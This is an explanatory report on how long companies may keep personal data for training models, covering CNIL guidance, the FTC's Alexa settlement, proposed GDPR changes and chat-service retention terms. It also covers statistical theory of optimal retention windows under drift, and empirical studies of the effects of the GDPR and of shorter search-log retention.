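The lender could apply this without much trouble. After each annual refit, it would move the labelled loan records out of the modelling team's reach and drop the fields the model does not use. At the next refit, an authorised employee would retrieve the records the new model needs, and the lender would delete those that had reached their end date. Its engineers would lose the convenience of a permanent training table they could query at any time.

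The rule's weak point is that CNIL sets no maximum. A company that retrains every year will always have another improvement planned, and "several years" could describe either the lender's 24 months or its 60. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) also accepts longer storage of training data when a company can justify and secure it. CNIL had in mind databases that took a large scientific and financial investment, some of which become standards for researchers. Loan files, which a lender collects in the normal course of business, do not obviously qualify.

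These are recommendations, and another country's regulator could take a stricter view. They still matter in France, because CNIL also enforces the GDPR there.

### The Alexa case

On 31 May 2023 Amazon agreed to pay 25 million dollars to settle US charges over its voice assistant Alexa. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept voice and location data for years and had used unlawfully held data to improve the Alexa algorithm. The Department of Justice filed the complaint on the FTC's behalf.

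Alexa stores a spoken request twice, as an audio file and as a text transcript. More than 800,000 children had their own profiles, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses, and Amazon linked the recordings to those profiles. The complaint alleged that Amazon broke the COPPA Rule in three ways. The rule allows companies to keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary, but Amazon kept children's recordings forever by default. When parents asked for deletion, it removed files from some databases but left transcripts in others. It also described deletion incorrectly, so parents never received the truthful notice that the rule requires.

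No general federal law limited how long Amazon could keep adults' data, so the charges that concerned adults rested on what Amazon had told users. It had said that they could delete their recordings and location data, and the FTC alleged that this was false. Amazon found the problem with location data in early 2018 and, according to the complaint, did not have it fully under control until early 2022.

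Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review them, and to improve speech recognition. The FTC agreed that the recordings were valuable for training, since children speak differently from adults, but treated this as a motive rather than a defence. The settlement barred Amazon from using location data, voice data and children's voice data covered by deletion requests for "the creation or improvement of any data product". Amazon also had to delete inactive child accounts. The announced terms did not require Amazon to destroy the speech models it had already trained, although the FTC had required this of Everalbum two years earlier.

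Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law", and the FTC's chair and another commissioner joined the statement. He objected to indefinite storage, but wrote that companies could improve their algorithms with data they had lawfully collected and kept. This is close to CNIL's position, except that Bedoya did not need to say how long the data could have been kept.

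Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had worked with the FTC before launching the children's version of Alexa, and that parents could delete recordings or choose not to save any. It kept other recordings until parents deleted them, partly to show parents how their children used the device and partly to "provide and improve our services". It also promised to remove child profiles inactive for more than 18 months, unless parents wanted to keep them.

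The first reason is a fair one for storing a recording where a parent can play it. It does not explain keeping a transcript after the parent has deleted the recording, which was the more damaging allegation. Because Amazon settled, no court decided whether improving speech recognition could have justified storing the recordings for a fixed period.

### What the FTC added in 2025

The FTC addressed AI training again when it amended the COPPA Rule. In commentary quoted by the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2025), the agency wrote that disclosing a child's personal information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a website or service and would require consent. Parents can agree to a service collecting their child's data while refusing to let the service share that data.

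The sentence covers disclosure to other companies. A speech-recognition company that trains its own model on recordings from its own app discloses nothing, so the rule's general requirements on notice, consent and retention would apply instead. An app that sends the recordings to an outside AI developer for training would need the parents' separate agreement.

Data Protection Report points out that the FTC did not say whether the consent requirement applies to training on data that a company collected before the amendments took effect. It adds that the FTC did not say what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training, or how the duty to delete applies to data the company has already used for training. The maximum fine in 2025 was $53,088 per violation.

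### Whether commercial training counts as research or statistics

Much of this reasoning would not apply in Europe if training counted as scientific research or a statistical purpose. Article 5 of the GDPR treats reuse for either as compatible with the original purpose. It also allows longer storage if the company processes the data solely for research or statistics and applies the safeguards in Article 89, such as pseudonymisation.

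The argument in favour starts from the GDPR's preamble, which describes scientific research and statistical purposes broadly. Recital 159 counts technological development, applied research and privately funded research as scientific research. Recital 162 defines statistical purposes as any processing necessary for surveys or for producing statistical results, and does not limit them to public bodies. In a 2013 opinion on the law that preceded the GDPR, Europe's privacy regulators had already said that statistical purposes could be commercial, and gave website analytics and market research as examples. *Regime Change?* (Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, 2016) presents the statistics provisions as a route for companies to reuse large datasets. A fitted loan-default model looks like a statistical result, since it is a list of weights that the lender estimated from thousands of loans.

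But Recital 162 also says that the result must be aggregate data, and that nobody may use it or the underlying personal data to support decisions about "any particular natural person". The lender fits its weights to decide whether a particular applicant gets a loan. A defender of the exemption could reply that the recital protects only the people in the training data and that the applicants are other people. The word "any" makes that reading difficult, and some applicants will be former borrowers whose files are in the training data. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but judges use them to interpret the articles.

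The research argument has a similar gap. The EDPB's guidelines on consent describe scientific research as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A team that compares ways of predicting default and publishes its methods might meet that description, but a lender's scheduled refit of last year's outdated model probably would not.

The statistics exemption seems better suited to using the same files to forecast how many of next year's 120,000 loans will default, so that the lender can set aside enough money. The forecast would be a single total, around 3,600, and no applicant's loan would depend on it. The lender could then argue for keeping old files longer, but it would have to keep them away from the scoring model and explain why monthly totals were not enough.

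Chat models are harder to classify. They are not usually used to make decisions about the people whose messages trained them, but they can memorise and repeat personal details, and then the result is not purely aggregate. CNIL lets developers who build systems for scientific research state a less detailed purpose initially, but it does not treat commercial training in general as research. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR that would allow research to also serve a commercial interest. That would help company laboratories more than it would help a lender that refits its model every year.

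### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The same proposal would explicitly cover AI training in the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new Article 88bis would state that a company may process personal data to develop and operate an AI system on the ground of legitimate interests.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads this as confirming what many developers already do. The provision refers to the existing legitimate-interests ground, so a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. People would have the right to object whatever legal ground the company used. Training sets could contain health data and other specially protected data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible,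 keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, by contrast, warns in *AI* (2026) that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful almost automatically, even for data that people typed into chats or social media decades ago. It also says the article's safeguards add nothing because they refer to duties that already apply to all processing, and it is right about that. Its larger claim depends on whether courts would treat the new article as having settled the balance of interests in companies' favour. If the article keeps its reference to the existing legal ground, as Cornelißen describes, a company could still lose on that balance.

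noyb's concern about old data arises only where companies have kept that data. A clearer legal ground for training would not set how long data may be kept, so the lender would still have to justify keeping it for 24 or 60 months under the storage limitation principle. The lender would gain some certainty at the second step but little at the fourth.

Another new article, 25a, would treat pseudonymised data as not personal when held by a third party that cannot identify the people they describe. A company that bought coded loan files from the lender might then train on them without following the GDPR, as long as it had no means of identifying the borrowers. A contractor that processed the files on the lender's behalf would still have to follow the GDPR.

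None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Negotiations between the EU institutions can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it plans to do in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in October. Lawyers who advise companies have also been critical, including Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, whom White cites as thinking that the Commission's original clauses on AI training would create more problems than they solved.

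### How long chat services keep conversations

The table gives the terms of chat services as of autumn 2025, as an example of how companies apply these ideas to their own data. The services change these terms often.

| Service | If the user allows training | If the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude, consumer plans | Up to five years | 30 days |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The same |
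| Google's Gemini app | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 72 hours, with activity storage switched off |

Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period in August 2025, when it asked consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Until then, its standard retention period had been 30 days. The longer period applied only to new or resumed chats, and business customers kept their separate terms. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic does not use it for future training. If a user withdraws permission, Anthropic also stops future use of their data, but training runs that have already begun are not affected.

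Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. First, the models it was releasing in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and keeping the data consistent over that time would make successive models behave more alike and upgrades smoother. Second, longer storage would help it train the classifiers that detect abuse and spam, which improve with data collected over longer periods.

The first reason is the kind that CNIL asks for, because it ties storage to the length of a development cycle. A cycle lasts 24 months, so this reason alone supports keeping chats for about two years. The rest of the five-year period has to be justified by consistency between models or by detecting misuse. In its explanation, Anthropic did not say how much worse either would be if it kept chats for three years.

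OpenAI's storage period does not depend on the training setting. If a user refuses training, OpenAI still keeps the chat history in case the user wants to reread it. That purpose is separate from training and ends when the user deletes the chat. OpenAI's 30-day deletion does not apply to chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

Google links training to chat storage, so a Gemini user who turns off activity storage to keep chats out of training also loses most of the chat history. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and Google keeps those separately from the user's account for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity or has chosen a three-month limit.

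### What regulators obtained in autumn 2026

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Much of this work is voluntary. Companies show the regulator a product before launch and it recommends changes, a process it describes in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had committed not to train models on private messages. They had planned to use messages that their AI agents could read once a user connected an email or messaging account. The regulator said that such training does not comply with the GDPR, partly because the people who write to the user may not know that an agent is reading their messages.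 It did not name the companies. Several of them also agreed not to train on specially protected data such as health information, and talks with the others continue.

The UK's result, which the ICO published on 8 October, covered more companies and was less specific. The ICO chose 11 developers for supervision in 2025 based on the risk of breaking the rules, UK market share and the use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Ten of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have made changes or committed to them. The ICO paused its work on the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into xAI's Grok chatbot.

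Most of the published changes concern how companies explain their use of personal data. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it processes their data at each stage of model development. Apple will add its purposes and exclusion filters to its legitimate interests assessment, the document in which a company records how it weighed its interest against people's rights. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that other developers promised stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards.

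Both companies' changes concern the first two steps, purpose and legal ground. The later steps received less attention. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists the five topics on which the ICO set out its expectations: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and specially protected data. Retention is not among them, and it has no chapter of its own in the Irish regulator's report on its supervision. The ICO also conceded that current ways of training large models are technically hard to reconcile with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government.

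## In theory, how much accuracy does a shorter history cost?

A lender that must justify storing each extra month of data needs to know how much that month improves its model's accuracy. It can estimate this from statistical theory, and the answer depends mainly on how many loans it makes and how fast borrowers' behaviour changes.

### A world that does not change

The simplest thing to estimate is the average default rate. Suppose the true rate is a constant 3%, and the lender estimates it by dividing the number of defaults among m past loans by m. The estimate will differ from 3% by chance, and its expected squared error is s²/m, where s² is the variance of one loan's outcome. If a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, then s² = 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. The square root of the expected squared error, here called the typical error, is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points.

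Cutting retention from 60 months to 24 reduces the lender's labelled loans from 480,000 to 120,000 and raises its typical error from 0.025 to 0.049 percentage points. With a quarter of the data, the squared error is four times as large, so the typical error doubles. On 120,000 new loans a year, an error of 0.049 points means predicting about 59 defaults too many or too few, out of 3,600.

The accuracy gap between keeping and deleting records widens with time. After eleven years, a lender that never deleted anything would have 1.2 million labelled loans and a typical error of 0.016 points. Under 24-month retention, it would still have 120,000 loans and an error of 0.049 points. *Online Algorithms with Limited Data Retention* shows more generally that an algorithm keeping only the latest m records has a squared error of at least about 1/m, however many records it has seen.

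### Adding drift

Default rates change, and when they do, old loans still provide useful data but also bias the estimate. The calculation below is a simplified example for the invented lender and does not come from a published paper.

Suppose the true default rate moves by r every month, always in the same direction. The lender makes n loans a month and averages the outcomes of the latest W labelled months. Its estimate can be wrong because of chance and because of drift:

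- The window contains nW loans, so chance contributes a squared error of s²/(nW).
- The newest month in the window is up to date and the oldest is almost W months out of date. On average the loans are about W/2 months old, so the estimate lags the newest month by about rW/2.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the same two effects in regressions fitted on a rolling window. Their variance is of order 1/W, and their estimates describe conditions about W/2 periods ago. Squaring the lag and adding the noise gives:

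squared error ≈ s²/(nW) + (rW/2)²

A longer window reduces the noise and increases the lag. The best window is the one at which another month would add as much squared error through lag as it removes through noise. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives s²/(nW²) = r²W/2, and multiplying both sides by 2W²/r² gives W³ = 2s²/(nr²). Therefore:

W = (2s²/(nr²))^(1/3)

Because of the cube root, the best window is fairly insensitive to the inputs. A lender with eight times as many loans a month needs a window half as long. If drift is ten times slower, the best window is about 4.6 times as long.

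### The lender's numbers

Suppose first that the default rate drifts by 0.01 percentage points a month, from 3% to 3.12% in a year. Then r = 0.0001, nr² = 0.0001, and W³ = 0.0582/0.0001 = 582, so the best window is about 8 months. The lender still has 12 labelled months under 24-month retention, so the limit doesn't reduce its accuracy. If it kept 60 months of files and averaged all 48 labelled months, its typical error would be 0.24 percentage points, more than three times the error of the 8-month window.

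If drift is 0.001 points a month, W³ = 58,200, so the best window is about 39 months. If the lender can keep only 12 months of data, its typical error rises from 0.034 to 0.050 points.

A shorter history reduces accuracy more for small groups. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly loans go to self-employed borrowers, and the lender wants a separate default rate for them. With the faster drift, the best window for this group is about 23 months, so the same limit that didn't reduce accuracy for the whole loan book does reduce it for this group.

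The table assumes that the lender always uses the best window it still has, and that the group also defaults at about 3%.

| Loans a month | Drift, points a month | Best window | Typical error with 48 labelled months (points) | Typical error with 12 labelled months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | as long as possible | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 39 months | 0.034 | 0.050 |
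| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8 months | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 105 months | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 23 months | 0.20 | 0.23 |

A scorecard estimates a weight for each input as well as an average. In a linear regression, the noise grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so fitting 20 weights on 10,000 loans a month is about as noisy as estimating one average from 500. The bottom two rows are therefore probably a better guide to the lender's actual model than the top three.

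The formula also leaves out the label delay. It gives the error relative to the newest labelled month, which is already a year old when the lender fits the model. With the faster drift, the default rate has moved another 0.12 points since then, which is more than the typical error of 0.072 points for the whole loan book. No retention period can remove this delay. Including it changes the squared error to s²/(nW) + r²(W/2 + 12)² and shortens the best windows from 8 months to between 4 and 5, and from 39 months to 32.

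### How the lender could find out its drift

The lender needs to know r to use the formula, but a short history makes r hard to measure. Chance alone moves the default rate of 10,000 loans by about 0.17 points from one month to the next. A straight line fitted through 12 monthly rates has a typical error in its slope of about 0.014 points a month, which is larger than the faster drift. With 48 monthly rates, the typical error is about 0.002 points a month, small enough to detect the faster drift but not the slower one. A lender with 12 labelled months therefore can't tell from its own data whether the limit has no effect on its accuracy or raises its error by half. Older monthly totals would be enough for this check, even without the loan files.

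Some algorithms choose a window without being given an estimate of the drift. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) proposes one that compares the average over each possible window with the averages over all shorter ones. When two averages differ by more than chance can explain, the algorithm treats the excess as drift. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and noise. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its error is as low as if the user had known the drift in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves a similar guarantee, with error within a constant factor of the best window's.

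Such an algorithm can only compare windows within the data a company still holds. If it picks the longest one, 12 months in the lender's case, that suggests a longer window might have been better, but doesn't show by how much.

Published theory also supports the form of the lender's formula. Han and colleagues consider one observation per period and an average that moves by at most Δ per period, in any direction. The best window is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3). They cite a 1997 proof by Barve and Long that this is the best possible rate. In the lender's formula, r is raised to the same power as Δ.

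The same exponent appears in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026). Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast and uses past errors to set its width, so that the range contains the true value a chosen share of the time. With T past observations and smooth drift, the best number of past errors to use is about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that means using 100 errors when there are 1,000 past observations. Under the paper's assumptions, no conformal method can improve on the resulting rate.

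### Other kinds of drift

The formula assumes that the default rate moves steadily in one direction. A lender that knew this could extrapolate the trend and would have less reason to discard old data. Other patterns of change lead to different window lengths.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) works out the best window of history for continual learning, in which a model trains on a sequence of changing tasks. If the tasks vary within fixed bounds, more history always helps. If they wander at random, so that the expected squared distance from the present grows in proportion to elapsed time, the best window is finite. If they move steadily in one direction, the best window is the current task alone.

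The last result is more extreme than the lender's 8 or 39 months because the learner in that paper takes the same number of training steps whatever its window, so old data do not give it extra examples the way they do for a lender. In a simulation with random drift, the best window fell from 173 tasks to 1 as the length of each task rose from 1 step to 1,000. The lender's formula also gives a shorter window when each month brings more data. Lanzillotta and colleagues stress that they have shown only that keeping everything is not always best, and that it still can be in some settings.

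The type of model matters as well. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide the error of a model that predicts stock returns into three parts: misfit, which remains even in the best model of the chosen type; noise from limited data; and drift, which comes from differences between past and present conditions. A flexible model has less misfit but more noise, so it needs a longer history, which exposes it to more drift.

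In an example from Capponi and colleagues, a straight-line model and a flexible model both learn from one observation per period while the relation drifts by η. Ignoring constants, the best window is η^(−1/2) for the straight-line model and η^(−3/5) for the flexible model. With η = 0.0001, the best windows are 100 and about 250 periods, so a limit of 100 periods would make the flexible model less accurate without affecting the straight-line model. If drift is fast enough compared with the extra pattern the flexible model can capture, the straight-line model predicts better even when each model has its best window. Capponi and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the loss of accuracy from drift in the worst case, and they report the same trade-off in US industry returns.

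A company that replaces a simple scorecard with a larger model therefore needs a longer history. If it also shortens its retention period, it may lose some or all of the benefit of the larger model.

### When old conditions return

Old loans can become more useful again if old conditions return, as they can in a recession, but the formula assumes that a loan only becomes less useful with age. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies an average that jumps between a few recurring values, where the learner does not know the values or when the jumps happen.

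If the value being learned jumps S times over T periods, a learner that starts afresh after each jump has a total error proportional to √(ST). If it could recognise when a value returned and pool all the data from earlier periods with that value, the total would be proportional to √(MT), where M is the number of distinct values. For example, if the economy switches eight times between normal times and recession, then S = 8 and M = 2, and reusing old data halves the total error.

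It is hard to tell which old data match the present, because the learner detects each jump late and may miss a short one, so some stored blocks mix data from two states. Each use of a mixed block adds a small bias, and these biases accumulate. Gafni and colleagues' algorithm starts a new block wherever it detects a jump. It reuses only the blocks whose averages are compatible with current data, and it caps each block's total influence. In one constructed case, the total error without the cap grows at least as fast as T^(5/8), apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of T^(1/2). Gafni and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can get the full benefit of reuse if the number of jumps grows much faster than √T.

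For the lender, this is probably the best theoretical argument for a long retention period. Under the 24-month limit, it will usually have deleted every loan from one recession before the next begins. But the argument holds only if recessions resemble each other and the lender notices quickly that one has started. Gafni's learner receives each outcome immediately, whereas the lender waits a year to find out whether a loan defaults.

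### First in, first deleted

The results so far compare windows and assume that the company can fit its model on any of them, but a fixed limit can also cause problems in the fitting itself. Li, Wang and Cheng (2020), in *Online Forgetting Process for Linear Regression Models*, studied a learner that holds s records and deletes the oldest each time a new one arrives. Each record has d inputs and an outcome, which is a sum of the inputs multiplied by fixed weights, plus random noise. At each step the learner estimates the weights from its s records, predicts the next outcome, and then receives the true one.

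The estimate comes from ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the stored records. To compute it, the learner builds a d-by-d matrix by multiplying each record's inputs by each other and adding up the results over all the records. It then has to invert this matrix, which is possible only if the matrix has full rank, meaning that the stored records vary enough to separate each input's effect from the others'.

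Deleting a record can break this condition. Suppose the lender's model has a yes-or-no input for boat loans, and the lender has a record of only one boat loan. If the lender deletes that record, the learner can no longer estimate the weight for boat loans, because the remaining data contain none. Adding a new boat loan would restore the rank, and deleting it would lower the rank again. Li and colleagues call this the "rank swinging phenomenon". Even before the rank falls, the estimate can become very unstable if the data barely separate two inputs.

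They illustrate it with 100 inputs, one of which is switched on at random in each record. A memory of 20 records can cover at most 20 inputs, and a memory of 100 covers about 63 on average, because some inputs appear several times and others never. Even 500 records cover all 100 inputs only about half the time. The lender has 120,000 labelled loans and perhaps 20 inputs, so it would rarely have this problem except with very rare categories.

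Li and colleagues prove that the learner's total error grows at most in proportion to the number of predictions, T, and their simulations show this linear growth. If the learner kept every record, its typical error would shrink like 1/√t as the number of records t grew, giving a total error of order √T. With a fixed memory, the typical error levels off at about √(d/s), up to constants, so each new prediction adds about the same amount to the total. Linear growth therefore means that accuracy stops improving, not that the model gets steadily worse.

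They also measure how much error each deletion adds. The amount is zero if the remaining records can reproduce everything the deleted record contributed. Otherwise it is positive, as it is at almost every step.

The proposed remedy is ridge regression, which adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the matrix. The matrix then always has full rank, and the weights shrink towards zero. In the adaptive version, the learner recalculates λ at each step from the number of stored records, their largest input and the spread of their outcomes. In tests over 3,000 steps with 100 inputs and 20 to 80 stored records, the adaptive version was the best or close to the best, and it handled noisy data better than most fixed choices of λ. Its total error still grew linearly with the number of steps, because ridge regression makes the calculation stable but does not give the learner more records.

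The growth slowed only when the learner received two, three or four records for each one it deleted. An expanding company is in this position. If it has a 24-month limit and makes more loans every year, its training set keeps growing even though the period it covers does not. The invented lender makes 10,000 loans every month, so its training set stays the same size.

Deletion on request follows a different pattern because it removes only some records. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) studies a model that updates after each of T records and must also remove the influence of k deleted ones. For a well-behaved class of loss functions, the total extra error is at most of order log T + k² + dk^2.2/ε, where ε is smaller when the model must more closely match one that never saw the deleted records. If k stays fixed while T grows, the deletions have little effect in the long run.

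The k² term makes the bound much less useful when many people request deletion. If 1% of borrowers did, k would be 4,800 and k² about 23 million, far more than the 480,000 loans in the lender's training set, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The actual loss of accuracy might still be small, since deleting 1% of the loans at random raises the noise part of the squared error by only about 1%.

### Matching a lender that keeps everything

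In the earlier calculation, a lender with 12 labelled months in a stable world has a typical error that never falls below 0.049 points. This assumes that the lender uses all the records it is allowed to keep and treats them equally. *Online Algorithms with Limited Data Retention* shows that a lender could do much better by deleting some records early.

The algorithm in that paper may store only records from one round to the next, and it must delete each record within m rounds of its arrival. It may not keep running totals, averages or model weights. It can choose only which recent records to keep, and it uses that choice to store information about the records it has deleted.

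Suppose the lender's default rate over all its past loans is 3.02%, and it wants to carry that number forward without writing it down. The latest month's 10,000 loans include 300 defaults, a rate of 3.00%. If the lender deletes 66 of the repaid loans early, the remaining 9,934 have a default rate of 3.02%. Anyone who knows the method can then calculate the old rate from the new files. A rule that limits how long the lender may keep a record does not stop it from deleting one sooner.

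The full algorithm repeats this with every batch of m records, in the simplest case as follows:

1. It calculates the average of the records it kept from the previous batch, which is its running estimate.
2. It splits the new batch in half and averages one half.
3. It moves the running estimate part of the way towards that new average, by a fraction 1/t at batch t, as in an ordinary running average.
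4. It searches the other half for the subset whose average is closest to the updated estimate, keeps that subset and deletes everything else.

The search works because a set of records has many subsets. Twenty records have about a million subsets, and at least one is likely to have an average very close to any target near the true average. The proof assumes that the values are spread continuously around the true average. Default outcomes are only 0 or 1, so many subsets have the same average, and the lender would need more records than the theorem implies.

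To estimate the average of records that each contain d numbers with squared error ε, the algorithm needs to keep each record for about d·log(d/ε) rounds, times a constant that depends on the data. For linear regression with d inputs, the figure is about d²·log(d)·log(d/ε). When d = 1, reducing the squared error of an estimated average from 1/100 to 1/10,000 only doubles the retention time. An algorithm that averages the latest records would need to keep a hundred times as many for the same improvement. Choosing which records to keep does not reduce the total number the algorithm must see, which is still about d/ε.

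The paper also proves that if m is below d·log(1/ε)/(log d + log log(1/ε)), any algorithm that follows the rule has a squared error above ε at least two times in three. This holds even if the algorithm is given the true average and only has to store it. A set of m records has 2^m subsets, so the choice of subset can represent at most 2^m values, which limits how precisely it can record the average.

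Like Li and colleagues, the paper assumes that every record comes from the same distribution, and it leaves distributions that change over time to future work. If the default rate drifts, an algorithm that matches the accuracy of keeping every record forever also lags behind the current rate as that approach does, and a window of 8 or 39 months would be better for the lender.

For lawmakers, the result means that a limit on storage does not ensure that deleted data is forgotten. In the paper's example, one extremely large value in the first batch raises the running estimate, so the algorithm keeps the largest values of the second batch to match it, then the largest values of the third. The average stays high for many batches after the algorithm has deleted the original record. In a smaller example with three records per batch, someone who sees only the records the algorithm kept can work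 out the value of one it deleted.

A company could arrive at the method in these examples simply by seeking accurate estimates, without trying to get round the law. The paper concludes that laws need to regulate what an algorithm reveals as well as what it stores. The concern is greatest for small groups and unusual people. One borrower among 120,000 hardly changes the average, but one very large loan in a group of 50 could affect it for years. The paper's rule is also stricter than the deletion laws described earlier, which generally allow a company to keep using a lawfully trained model after deleting the training records. For most companies, keeping the model is the easiest way to preserve what they learned from old data.

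## What has been measured when companies kept less data?

In theory, cutting the lender's labelled history from 48 months to 12 could double its typical error or leave it unchanged, depending on how fast the default rate drifts. Measurements could narrow that range, but companies rarely publish tests of their own retention periods. Most of the evidence comes from economists who studied what happened after laws or regulators pushed companies to give up data, and from computer scientists who tested recommender systems on public datasets.

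These studies do not all test the same use of old data. A company can use an old record to train a model, as one of many examples from which the model learns a general pattern, or feed it into a finished model to make a prediction about the same person. Suppose someone repaid a loan from the invented lender four years ago and now applies for another. The old file could help the lender fit its default model and assess this applicant. A 24-month limit ends both uses, but one loss can be larger than the other.

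### Storage and computing after the GDPR

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) measured how much European firms reduced their data after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They used records from one of the largest cloud providers, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet. The records show how many gigabytes each of 37,304 firms stored each month and how many core-hours of computing it bought. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour.

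The study compares firms that used only European data centres with firms that used only American ones, within the same industry and with similar earlier cloud use. Before the GDPR, the two groups followed parallel trends. Two years after it took effect, the European firms stored 25.7% less data than the American firms and used 15.4% less computing. The results were similar when firms that used several cloud providers were excluded, so the drop probably does not come from firms moving their files elsewhere.

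They then estimated how much more expensive data would have had to become for firms to cut back this much. The average increase was 22.4%, ranging from 15.3% in manufacturing to 28.1% in software. Firms could not easily make up for missing data by buying more computing. If data became 10% more expensive relative to computing, firms would reduce their use of data relative to computing by an estimated 3% to 4%.

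The effect on total costs was small. Data made up 23% of what firms spent on data and computing, so the combined cost rose by 3.9%. Data and computing are a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across EU firms in the industries studied, the increase comes to 18.1 billion euros a year.

None of these figures measures how well a model predicts. Suppose the invented lender reduced its storage by 26%. Deleting duplicate backups would leave its default model as accurate as before, but deleting the oldest 156,000 of its 600,000 loan files would remove 32.5% of its labelled loans. The cloud provider's records would look the same in both cases. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see which data the firms held or what the firms used it for, and the gigabytes in their sample include website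 photographs and accounting files as well as training sets.

The 25.7% is also a difference between European and American firms, so a European firm could contribute to it by adding data more slowly than an American one, without deleting anything. The GDPR changed much more than retention, including rules on security and on people's requests for their data, and the study cannot separate these effects. It leaves out multinational firms, which probably include many of the companies with the largest models. The cost estimate infers how useful data are from what firms spend on them, so it would miss a lender's losses on bad loans after its scorecard got worse, because those losses don't appear in cloud bills.

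### Search engines that shortened their logs

*Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) comes closer to measuring quality. It examines three changes in how long Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing kept identifiable search logs. In April 2008 the EU's data protection advisory group, the Article 29 Working Party, had recommended that search engines keep their logs for a shorter time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. In April 2011 Yahoo lengthened its period from 3 months to 18. Google did not change its policy during this time, so it could serve as a comparison.

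The economists had no access to the companies' own quality tests, so they used data from the market-research firm Experian Hitwise on the 20 sites that British users most often visited straight after each search engine. They took a visit to another search page, on the same engine or a different one, as a sign that the first search had failed. A typical search site received 0.85% of the clicks leaving an engine. They compared the change in these clicks at the engine that altered its policy with the change at the other engines over the same weeks.

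The table shows the estimated effect in percentage points of outgoing clicks, with the standard error in brackets. A positive number means more repeat searches, and so worse results. Each column covers a different length of time around the change.

| Change in retention | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, from 13 months to 3 | −0.015 (0.122) | −0.123 (0.195) | −0.173 (0.229) |
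| Bing, from 18 months to 6 | −0.052 (0.041) | −0.037 (0.098) | −0.046 (0.140) |
| Yahoo, from 3 months to 18 | 0.013 (0.121) | 0.065 (0.110) | 0.069 (0.104) |

None of the nine estimates differs detectably from zero. In every estimate, repeat searches fell slightly after the two cuts or rose slightly after the extension, the opposite of what a search engine defending long retention would expect. Chiou and Tucker conclude that old search data give a company less of an advantage than people often suppose. They suggest that searchers mostly want recent information and that many searches are new. Google said in 2008 that 20% of each day's searches were ones it had not received in the previous 90 days.

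The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval (about two standard errors either side of the estimate) for the effect of Yahoo's cut over six months runs from −0.62 to +0.28 percentage points. The upper end would be a rise of about a third in the average search site's share of clicks, which any search company would notice. The two-month estimate for Bing is much more precise and rules out a rise of more than about 3%, but two months is a short time, and a ranking system that had already learned from the older logs might have kept most of that knowledge for a while.

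The policies also removed less than a deletion rule would. Microsoft said it would delete the internet address attached to each search after six months, and Yahoo said it would anonymise users' personal information after 90 days. Neither company promised to destroy the full logs. A search engine can learn which result people prefer for a given query from pooled clicks, without knowing who clicked. The study therefore mainly tests the value of being able to link old searches to a person. For the lender, the closest comparison would be removing borrowers' identities from old loan files while keeping the rows for training.

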